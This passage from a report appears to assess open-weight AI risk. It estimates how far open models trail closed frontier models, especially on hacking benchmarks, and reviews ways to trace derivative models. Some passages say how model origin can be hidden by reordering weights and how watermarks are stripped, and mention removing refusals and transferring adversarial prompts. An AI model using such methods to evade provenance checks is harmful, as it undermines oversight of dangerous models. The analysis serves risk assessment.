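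These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers build many of the same improvements into their models before release, and there are few newer ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated a gain of about 10 from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. The effect varied by subject, and about a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement. Outsiders can make this change too, as DeepSeek did when it trained Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's reasoning. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues made what they consider a first attempt to measure how much harnesses currently contribute, but their data were too coarse to separate the effects of a harness's parts.

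A more basic limitation of the unit is that it applies to one test at a time. A gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model equivalent to one with 20 times the training in general. An assessor also can't use the unit to work out how gains combine. In one of the 2023 examples, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned technical text gave a gain of about 5 on science tests. When the model also produced many answers and submitted the most common one, the gain was more than 6. On mathematics, the same addition raised the gain from more than 67 to more than 2,000. Most of these figures are minimums, so the comparison is rough, but the benefit of voting clearly depended on the subject. Davidson and colleagues left open how much improvement several changes can provide together.

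### A worked example with overlapping gains

An invented example shows how to calculate ecosystem capability when several additions are available. The task *d* is a set of 100 problems, and the score is the number solved, averaged over repeated runs. The actor *a* is a developer with some fine-tuning experience. The model *m* solves 30 problems as published, with a plain harness.

Three additions are available. Fine-tuning costs $300 and, when used alone, lets the model solve 12 more problems. A free harness lets it solve 20 more, and a larger token budget lets it solve 15 more for $400. Adding up the gains gives 12 + 20 + 15 = 47, for a predicted score of 77.

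But some of the additions solve the same problems. Six of the problems that fine-tuning solves are also among the harness's 20. Fine-tuning and the larger budget have four problems in common, the harness and the larger budget nine, and three problems belong to all of these groups. To count each problem once, subtract the pairs and add back the three that this removes once too often:

12 + 20 + 15 − 6 − 4 − 9 + 3 = 31

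That would give a score of 61. But suppose another four problems need both the harness and the larger budget, because the model can use the extra tokens only if the harness helps it keep track of its work. (AISI's test with 50 million tokens needed a tool of this kind.) The full combination would then score 65.

| Additions | Extra cost | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 30 |
| Fine-tuning | $300 | 42 |
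| Harness | $0 | 50 |
| Larger token budget | $400 | 45 |
| Fine-tuning and harness | $300 | 56 |
| Fine-tuning and larger token budget | $700 | 53 |
| Harness and larger token budget | $400 | 60 |
| All three | $700 | 65 |

Ecosystem capability is 65 for an actor with $700 to spend on additions. With $500 it is 60, because the actor can't pay for both fine-tuning and the larger token budget. Even with no money to spend it is 50, compared with 30 for the published model.

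The bare score of 30 is too low for every budget in the example, because even an actor without money can use the harness. The sum of 77 is too high here, but such a sum isn't a safe upper limit. If 20 problems had needed both the harness and the larger budget, instead of four, the full combination would have scored 81.

An assessor can test all eight combinations of three additions, but ten additions have 1,024 combinations, which is too many if each test takes days. The assessor can instead start with every addition the actor could afford and remove one at a time. This takes 11 tests for ten additions, and it detects gains that appear only when additions work together, which testing each one alone on the bare model would miss.

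## How far does the open ecosystem trail the closed frontier?

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. If a closed model first solves half of a set of problems in January and an open-weight model does so in June, the lag at that level is five months. Nearly all published estimates compare the best single models and leave out the fine-tuning, special harnesses and combinations described in the previous section.

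### Looking back and looking forward

An analyst can measure the lag in two directions. To find the backward-looking gap, the analyst takes today's best open-weight model and looks up when the closed frontier (the best closed model at any given time) stood at the same level. The forward-looking gap is the time until an open-weight model matches today's best closed one. If F(t) is the best closed score at date t and O(t) the best open-weight score, then:

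backward gap at t = t − (last date s on which F(s) ≤ O(t))

forward gap at t = (first date u on which O(u) ≥ F(t)) − t

The forward and backward gaps can differ a lot. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead on 12 September 2024 with 136.6. DeepSeek's R1 passed that score on 20 January 2025 with 139.7, so the forward gap from o1-mini was 130 days. But OpenAI had released the full o1, which scored 142.7, on 17 December. R1's backward gap, measured from when the frontier passed its level, was therefore 34 days.

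People preparing for misuse usually want to know the forward gap, which is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models. Nobody can measure it until an open-weight model has caught up, so published estimates are mostly backward-looking. Using one as a forecast assumes that open developers will keep up their pace. An average over past cases also leaves out the closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet, and those may be the hardest to match.

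The measured lag also depends on whether an open model is dated by its launch or by the release of its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held the weights back for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals has to wait for the weights, so measuring from launch to launch slightly understates the lag for them.

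### Epoch's general index

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared open and closed models going back to January 2023. For each score that both groups had reached, it measured how much later the open-weight models reached it. The average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch reported as around three, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Averaged across dates, the best open-weight model was 7 points behind, with an interval from 0 to 14.

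Epoch AI published a new estimate in May 2026, covering 1 January to 28 May. This time, for each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11.

The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened. Four months is well within the first estimate's interval, and the two estimates are calculated differently. One is the average gap across score levels from almost three years, and the other is the average across the days in a five-month period.

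### Why 8 points came out as four months

Four months also looks too short for a gap of 8 points. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 8 points should take about seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch treats ties. Each model's score is estimated from a limited set of benchmark results, so Epoch measures the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from those results and recalculating every score. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. An open-weight model that is probably worse can therefore count as level. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

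The measured lag of Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the end of the period, depends heavily on the rule. It scored 151.6 in Epoch's May data. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so a strict comparison gives a lag of 191 days on 28 May 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro later led with 154.2, until GPT-5.3 Codex arrived on 5 February with 155.9. If Kimi K2.6 counts as tied with GPT-5.2 Pro but not with GPT-5.3 Codex, its lag falls to 112 days.

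The remaining difference, between six months and seven, probably arises because Epoch's trend is a straight line through the scores of new leaders on their release dates, while the real frontier stays flat until the next release. The line had reached Kimi K2.6's level by mid-September 2025, two months before any closed model passed that level.

Epoch's tie rule can make the lag look shorter when a model has few benchmark results, because its score is more uncertain and it can more easily tie with a stronger model. Six months is the better central estimate for early 2026, while four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

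### The scale behind CAISI's chart

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, compares models with a method based on item response theory, which researchers first developed for human exams. Averaging each model's scores would be misleading, because the models haven't all taken the same tests and some tests are much harder than others. Item response theory estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task at the same time, and links them with a formula:

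odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty)/400)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The probability of success is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Ability minus difficulty | Odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91 per cent of the time. Chess ratings use the same scale.

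Software estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that make the models' actual results most likely. A model that solved 40 per cent of a hard test can rank above one that solved 60 per cent of an easy test. The method can also estimate missing results. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in one hacking benchmark and estimated its score on the whole benchmark as 32 per cent.

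The drawback is the assumption that one number describes a model's ability on everything in the chart. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at long programming tasks gets a score in between, which is too low for mathematics and too high for the programming tasks.

CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, CAISI judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so it trailed by about six months overall and four in cybersecurity. Epoch's scores agree fairly well under a strict comparison, which puts DeepSeek V4 Pro eight and a half months behind and GLM-5.2 just under seven.

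Results on individual benchmarks are more mixed than the overall verdict. The table gives CAISI's scores, in per cent, for GLM-5.2 and three closed models.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
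| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Writing exploits for browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics and science tests have become too easy to separate these models. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. Refusals don't explain the gap, since CAISI found none from GLM-5.2 in the ten tasks it checked.

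### The lag in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the most detailed measurements. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months.

AISI used 70 short tasks, in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in programs. It rated 18 of them as suitable for technically minded non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. (The previous section covers how much larger token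 budgets raise the scores themselves.)

The longer test was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack from the previous section, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times with up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than the 7 months at the top of AISI's range.

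AISI gives the network results less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may not have been able to carry out the next step, or it may have been able to but lost track of a long plan. A better harness could help with the second problem more easily than with the first.

In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI chose the 70 tasks to make the new results comparable with the old ones, so the two sets of results are better evidence of a trend than Epoch's two estimates. But the lower figure comes from only two new models, and AISI hasn't published the 2025 results in detail.

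The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost as much as one with Opus, so the lag might be shorter if measured at equal cost.

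### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A week after Kimi K3's launch, the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to above 40 per cent.

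Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 for GLM-5.2. (CAISI had measured 21.4 for GLM-5.2 two weeks before, so differences of a few points mean little.) The benchmark consists of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's overall score therefore understates how far it trails them on the outcome that matters most to an attacker.

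UK AISI and CAISI did not give an estimate of the lag in months, and their data would hardly support one. Kimi K3's position on the chart of overall cyber capability is based only on ExploitBench, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' positions.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a separate index for cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the leading open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. That gap is longer than the four months CAISI found for GLM-5.2, but the starting date may explain much of the difference, since a gap counted back from the present grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3 with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", counting back from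 October. If Epoch counted the same way for the index, GLM-5.3 matched the frontier of March or April and was four or five months behind when it came out in August.

In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. By the end of the year, open-weight models seemed to have done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December, reports results on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 came out in June, Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, a lag of about four months to the launch and five to the weights. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held" while open-weight models have become more capable. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

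There are also two estimates from outside cybersecurity. In September, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind the closed frontier on a visual reasoning test, in which models answer questions about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

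| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 if strict) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
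| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | About 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, simulated networks | 4 to 5 months |

### Gaps that open and close

Epoch's scores, as of September 2026, show that open-weight models trail the closed frontier much less steadily than an average lag can suggest.

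| Date | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B (129.0) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 1 |
| 12 September 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B (129.0) | o1-mini (136.6) | 8 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | o1 (142.7) | 3 |
| 11 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | 9 |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (152.0) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 10 |
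| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 5 |

In the summer of 2024, the best open-weight model had almost caught up with the closed frontier. OpenAI's first reasoning models then suddenly widened the gap, and DeepSeek's R1 closed most of it again. In 2026, the release of Kimi K3 halved the gap within a month. Assessors measuring it in mid-June and mid-July would have correctly reached quite different conclusions.

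New training methods also change which tests are informative. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark is a product of its era, so one fixed set shouldn't be used to measure all models. A mathematics test that separated models well in 2024 can make them all look equal in 2026, even as closed models have moved ahead on long tasks that involve using tools. The lag on the old test then disappears, although open-weight models still trail on those tasks.

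The same gap in points can also mean a different lag in time, depending on how fast the frontier is moving. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by 6 points a year, so an 8-point gap was a lag of 16 months. At 14 points a year, the same gap is a lag of about seven months.

Sparse attention, which Ding suspects has held open-weight models back, cannot explain most of the gap's widening in 2025. The table shows that the gap had already reached 9 points by December, when DeepSeek was the only developer discussed earlier that had released a model with sparse attention.

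### What makes the lag look too long

Evaluators may get less out of open-weight models than a determined user would. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate these models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which mainly tells the model how to lay out its answer. A fall from 98 to 90 per cent would cut the odds of success from 49:1 to 9:1, which is almost 300 points on CAISI's scale. An evaluator who didn't know about the prompt could have mistaken a formatting problem for a capability lag of months.

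Hosting causes similar errors. Evaluators who want to keep their test questions secret often send them to another company that runs the same weights instead of to the developer. That company may have compressed the model or set it up badly, which can be hard to notice. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. Closed models don't have this problem because their developers control the hosting.

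A developer can also hold back a skill on purpose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. Some of the remaining lag in cybersecurity may therefore be deliberate, and someone with suitable data might be able to train part of the skill back in.

The most important bias for measuring ecosystem capability is that these studies test one model at a time. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM 5.1 when each worked alone, yet the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 eight days before DeepSeek V4 Pro came out. The result shows that an estimated lag of five or eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone can be far too long for someone who also has GLM 5.1, though the test was too small to show that the real lag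 was eight days.

### What makes the lag look too short

Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Epoch thinks their developers may tune them more heavily to the public tests. Questions and answers from a public test can also end up in the training data, which is known as contamination. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months where the questions were private, but only 4 to 6 months where they were public. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, such as 60 per cent, and an open-weight model reaching it. The private figure may be somewhat too high, since poor hosting affects private tests most and some closed developers had access to questions that were supposed to be secret.

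CAISI's results only partly support the view that public benchmarks understate the gap. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's capability as roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark CAISI wrote. GLM-5.2 also trailed GPT-5.5 by far more on PortBench than on the public SWE-Bench Verified. If the scores are treated as success rates, GPT-5.5's odds of success were 5 times GLM-5.2's on PortBench and 1.4 times on SWE-Bench Verified. But Opus 4.8's odds were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both. Either Opus 4.8 benefits from the public test as much as GLM-5.2 does, or the two tests measure different skills.

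Developers' own comparisons deserve more suspicion. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 essentially tied on Epoch's index, at 157.3 and 157.7. Moonshot's figures could still be accurate, because a developer chooses which tests to publish.

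Closed companies don't release all their models. Epoch can't score a model that outsiders can't test, so its frontier includes only public models. AISI notes that Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's most capable model. Unreleased models are needed to compare companies' technical progress, but not to compare what the public can do with open-weight models with what it can do through a closed company's interface.

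These errors don't predictably cancel out. Better elicitation might take weeks or months off the lag, while private tests could add several months. Most estimates for individual models in 2026 fall between three and eight months, and the evidence isn't good enough to narrow that range for AI capability in general.

### What one lag figure can tell a risk assessor

A lag figure is most useful for estimating roughly when open-weight models will gain a skill. If a closed model shows a worrying new hacking skill in December 2026, the record since 2025 suggests that an open-weight model will have it around the middle of 2027, and possibly as early as spring. ("How is a threat model built for capabilities that no single developer holds?" covers how defenders can use that time.) These estimates work best for skills close to those that AISI and Epoch have tested. None of the lags above is for biology,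 and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields.

The same lag in months means a larger difference in capability when the frontier is moving faster, so the difference can grow even if the lag doesn't. On Epoch's furniture test, the best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. At that rate, a model seven months behind would score about 36 percentage points lower. Lyptus found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, so a model six months behind would manage tasks about half as long.

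A model half a year behind the frontier can still be good enough to do serious harm, so the lag does not measure danger. Lee (2026), for example, found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update. An attacker needs a model that can do the job, and it often doesn't matter whether a better one exists elsewhere.

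The more capable closed model may not be available to an attacker. CAISI and AISI tested closed models with their outer filters switched off to measure their full capability, but the public gets them with the filters on. Fable 5's customers, for example, got only about the performance of the older Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity requests, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the unfiltered Mythos 5. For an attacker who couldn't get vetted access, the weights Moonshot published in November were probably more useful than the closed product Anthropic had sold in June, although they were five months behind by AISI's measure.

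## Can the whole ecosystem be tracked?

Lag estimates describe the best few open-weight models. Tracking the rest of the ecosystem would require knowing which models exist, what each one descends from, what it can do, who runs it and where. Public information covers which models exist fairly well, but there is very little on who runs them or where.

### What the platforms record

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, put the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million in July 2026. Anyone can list them, along with their download counts and whatever documentation the uploaders wrote, but that documentation is often missing or incomplete. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that more than half of the models had no model card, fewer than 30 per cent named a parent and fewer than 15 per cent reported any accuracy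 figure. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper based on 500 model cards, concludes that the cards often fail to inform later developers about the particular risks of open-weight models.

Download counts don't show what people do with a model afterwards. Models that nobody uploads leave no record, and Horwitz and colleagues believe that private collections contain many more models than public ones do.

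### Reading ancestry from the weights

Uploaders often leave out a model's parent, so researchers try to infer it from the weights. Knowing the parent helps with safety testing. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial prompts developed on a base model work better on its descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models. Testers who know an unfamiliar model's ancestor can therefore start with prompts developed on that ancestor. One method of detecting backdoors also needs the base model's weights.

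Training from scratch starts with random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Cosine similarity, a standard measure of how close two sets of weights are, is 1 for proportional sets and about 0 for unrelated ones. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B with the original, the similarity was 0.998, versus 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

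The tool modelDNA reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each weight matrix it samples, always at the same positions so that samples from different models line up. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about two minutes and means downloading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes. The tool then compares the samples with stored ones from 37 base models, using cosine similarity and three other signals, such as how the spread of the attention weights varies from layer to layer.

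In a test with 13 derivatives and eight possible parents, modelDNA identified the right parent every time and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. The test was small, so the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3 per cent.

A similarity score between two models means little unless you know how unrelated models score. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, citing a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' layer-by-layer spreads. Huawei denied it. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until someone showed that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Their tool therefore prints the usual range for unrelated models next to every score, and it reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with a particular origin.

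The same samples can reveal the recipe of a merged model. Most merging methods add up the parents' weights in certain proportions, so a sample of the merged weights is the same mixture of the parents' samples:

y ≈ Σ αᵢ xᵢ, with Σ αᵢ = 1

Here y is the merged model's sample, each xᵢ is a parent's sample and each αᵢ is that parent's share. The creator of the model Monarch-7B had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the user has to supply the list of possible parents. If the true parent isn't on it, the calculation spreads the shares among more distant ancestors.

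None of these methods can detect distillation from a model's weights. The Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers would show up as descendants of Qwen, with no link to R1, the source of their reasoning skill. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents its test's ability to separate true descendants from distilled models as a strength, and the test did so perfectly on the paper's benchmarks. This is useful for settling who copied whose weights, but tracing a dangerous skill also requires the distillation links that the test leaves out.

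People can also hide a model's origin on purpose. Reordering or rotating the weights in the right way leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but defeats three of modelDNA's four signals. If a company builds a renamed model into a commercial product, outsiders can't read the weights. They would have to identify the model from its answers, using one of the methods listed in *Who Built This Model?* (2026).

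### Telling relatives from coincidences

Even a tiny error rate causes trouble on a platform with millions of models. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a method that screened 160 true pairs of base model and descendant, mixed with 2,400 unrelated pairs, with 99.32 per cent precision and 91.25 per cent recall. That works out at 146 true pairs found and one false alarm. Suppose a tracker used a method this accurate to find the descendants of one base model among 2.9 million models, and 1,000 descendants existed. It would find about 912 of them. But one false alarm per 2,400 comparisons would add about 1,200 unrelated models, so more than half of the list would be wrong. (An estimate from a single false alarm is very rough, and checking the number of layers first would rule out many candidates.)

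*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models were trained independently, with an error rate the user can set in advance. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them together with their connections leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If two models started from separate random numbers, unit 17 in one has no more in common with unit 17 in the other than with any other unit in that layer. The test measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles one of them many times and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are independent, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the original order gives a higher similarity than all of 99 shuffled copies.

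Reaching a probability of one in a billion this way would take a billion shuffles. Zhu and colleagues therefore also match the most similar units of the two models and calculate how closely the matching follows the original order, which gives very small probabilities without the shuffling. With a threshold of one in a billion, 2.9 million comparisons would produce about 0.003 false alarms.

Among 21 models with the Llama 2 design, the test correctly identified all 69 related pairs out of 210. One of the models was Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third of the original amount. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, came from Llama 2.

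Someone who shuffles the units after fine-tuning can defeat this test. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that first lines the units up again and also works on models with different designs. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had reused in a smaller model. Unlike the first test, it doesn't guarantee an exact error rate, though its results on 141 independent pairs were as expected. Both tests treat a distilled model as independent of its teacher.

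Comparing one pair of models takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons, with potentially thousands of new models arriving each day. Comparing each model with only a few dozen base models, as modelDNA does, would take much less work. At two minutes per model, 100 machines could sample 2.9 million models in about 40 days. Nobody seems to have done this yet, and modelDNA's public family tree has 55 models.

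### Watermarks and proofs of training

Developers could make their models easier to trace by watermarking them before release. They can train a model to respond in an unusual way to certain inputs, or add a faint pattern to its weights. Casper and colleagues report that quantization, fine-tuning, merging and pruning (removing parts of a model) can make current watermarks undetectable. More robust designs remain vulnerable to distillation and to several changes in a row. If the watermark depends on the software that generates the text, a user can turn it off.

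A developer might instead publish a cryptographic proof of how it trained a model, for example to show that it left out certain data. Producing such a proof for a training run with trillions of data points is currently far too expensive.

Casper and colleagues looked for mentions of provenance techniques in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 and found none. Watermarks also couldn't help track models already in circulation.

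### The atlas, and testing thousands of models

Horwitz and colleagues propose to put everything known about public models into one "model atlas". Each model is a point, and arrows lead from it to the models derived from it. The points include information such as test scores and licences, and the arrows show what changed between models and which data was used. A first version shows about 63,000 models from the better-documented parts of Hugging Face.

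The researchers also used the map to estimate missing test scores. Mistral-7B's family had 17,500 models, but only about 300 had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. For each of the others, they averaged the scores of its closest relatives on the map. Estimates based on five relatives were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a method that ignored the family tree.

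There doesn't seem to be a published study that ran a test of dangerous capabilities on thousands of derivatives, and the cost may be one reason. In AISI's cybersecurity tests with large token budgets, an attempt cost about $10 on average. At that price, one attempt at each of 96 tasks would cost $960 per model, or almost $17 million for the whole Mistral-7B family. Testing 300 of its members would cost about $290,000. (Models this small would be cheaper to run.)

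Estimating the rest from those 300 would miss the models a risk assessor most wants to find, derivatives that are far better than their relatives, because an average of several scores can't be higher than the highest of them. Testing at random wouldn't solve the problem either. If ten of the 17,500 models were exceptionally dangerous, a random sample of 300 would have only a 16 per cent chance of including any of them. A tracker therefore has to choose some models because there is reason to suspect them.

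### How use restrictions fade

Conditions on a model's use, such as those in Google's Gemma licence, stay visible only if each uploader repeats them. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly these conditions disappear. The October 2025 data cover 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories and 1,033,781 links between parent and child models. The researchers started with 1,916 original models that had ethical restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten generations.

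The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 generations. The share after *h* generations is roughly 2^(−h/1.31), which gives 59 per cent after one generation, 35 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three.

Xu and colleagues also found that the public evidence was good enough to tell whether a restriction applied to a model in 38 per cent of cases after one generation, 26 per cent after six and 9 per cent after seven, though the share sometimes rose above half in between. They call the point where it falls below 20 per cent the "governance horizon", which here is seven generations. The low share after one generation matters more in practice, because most derivatives are only a generation or two from their base model.

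The true loss is probably greater, because the researchers found the family links through tags, model cards and file names, and so missed derivatives whose developers hid the parent model. The restrictions may still be legally binding, but someone looking at a derivative's page can't tell that they exist.

Xu and colleagues simulated several rules that a platform could introduce. Under one, undocumented models automatically inherit their strictest parent's terms. This didn't move the horizon until the platform applied it to more than half of the undocumented models, because many families have no stated terms to inherit. Requiring every model to declare a licence worked better, moving the horizon to an average of 8.5 generations when the rule reached half of the undocumented models and to 19.8 when it reached three-quarters. Part of that gain is artificial, because the simulation marks a model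 as restricted if nobody upstream stated any terms. This makes the model's status clear without revealing what the original developer wanted.

Licensing carries over better between software packages than between models on Hugging Face. On PyPI, the main repository for Python software, each package lists the packages it depends on in a machine-readable form. Xu and colleagues started from packages with a strict licence and found that average strictness fell from 1 to 0.42 within two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. The comparison is loose because they measured the strictness of licences on PyPI and the presence of evidence on Hugging Face. It still supports their proposal that platforms keep their own register of which model came from which. Hugging Face could start one by running an ancestry test on every upload and showing the terms of the base model the test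 finds.

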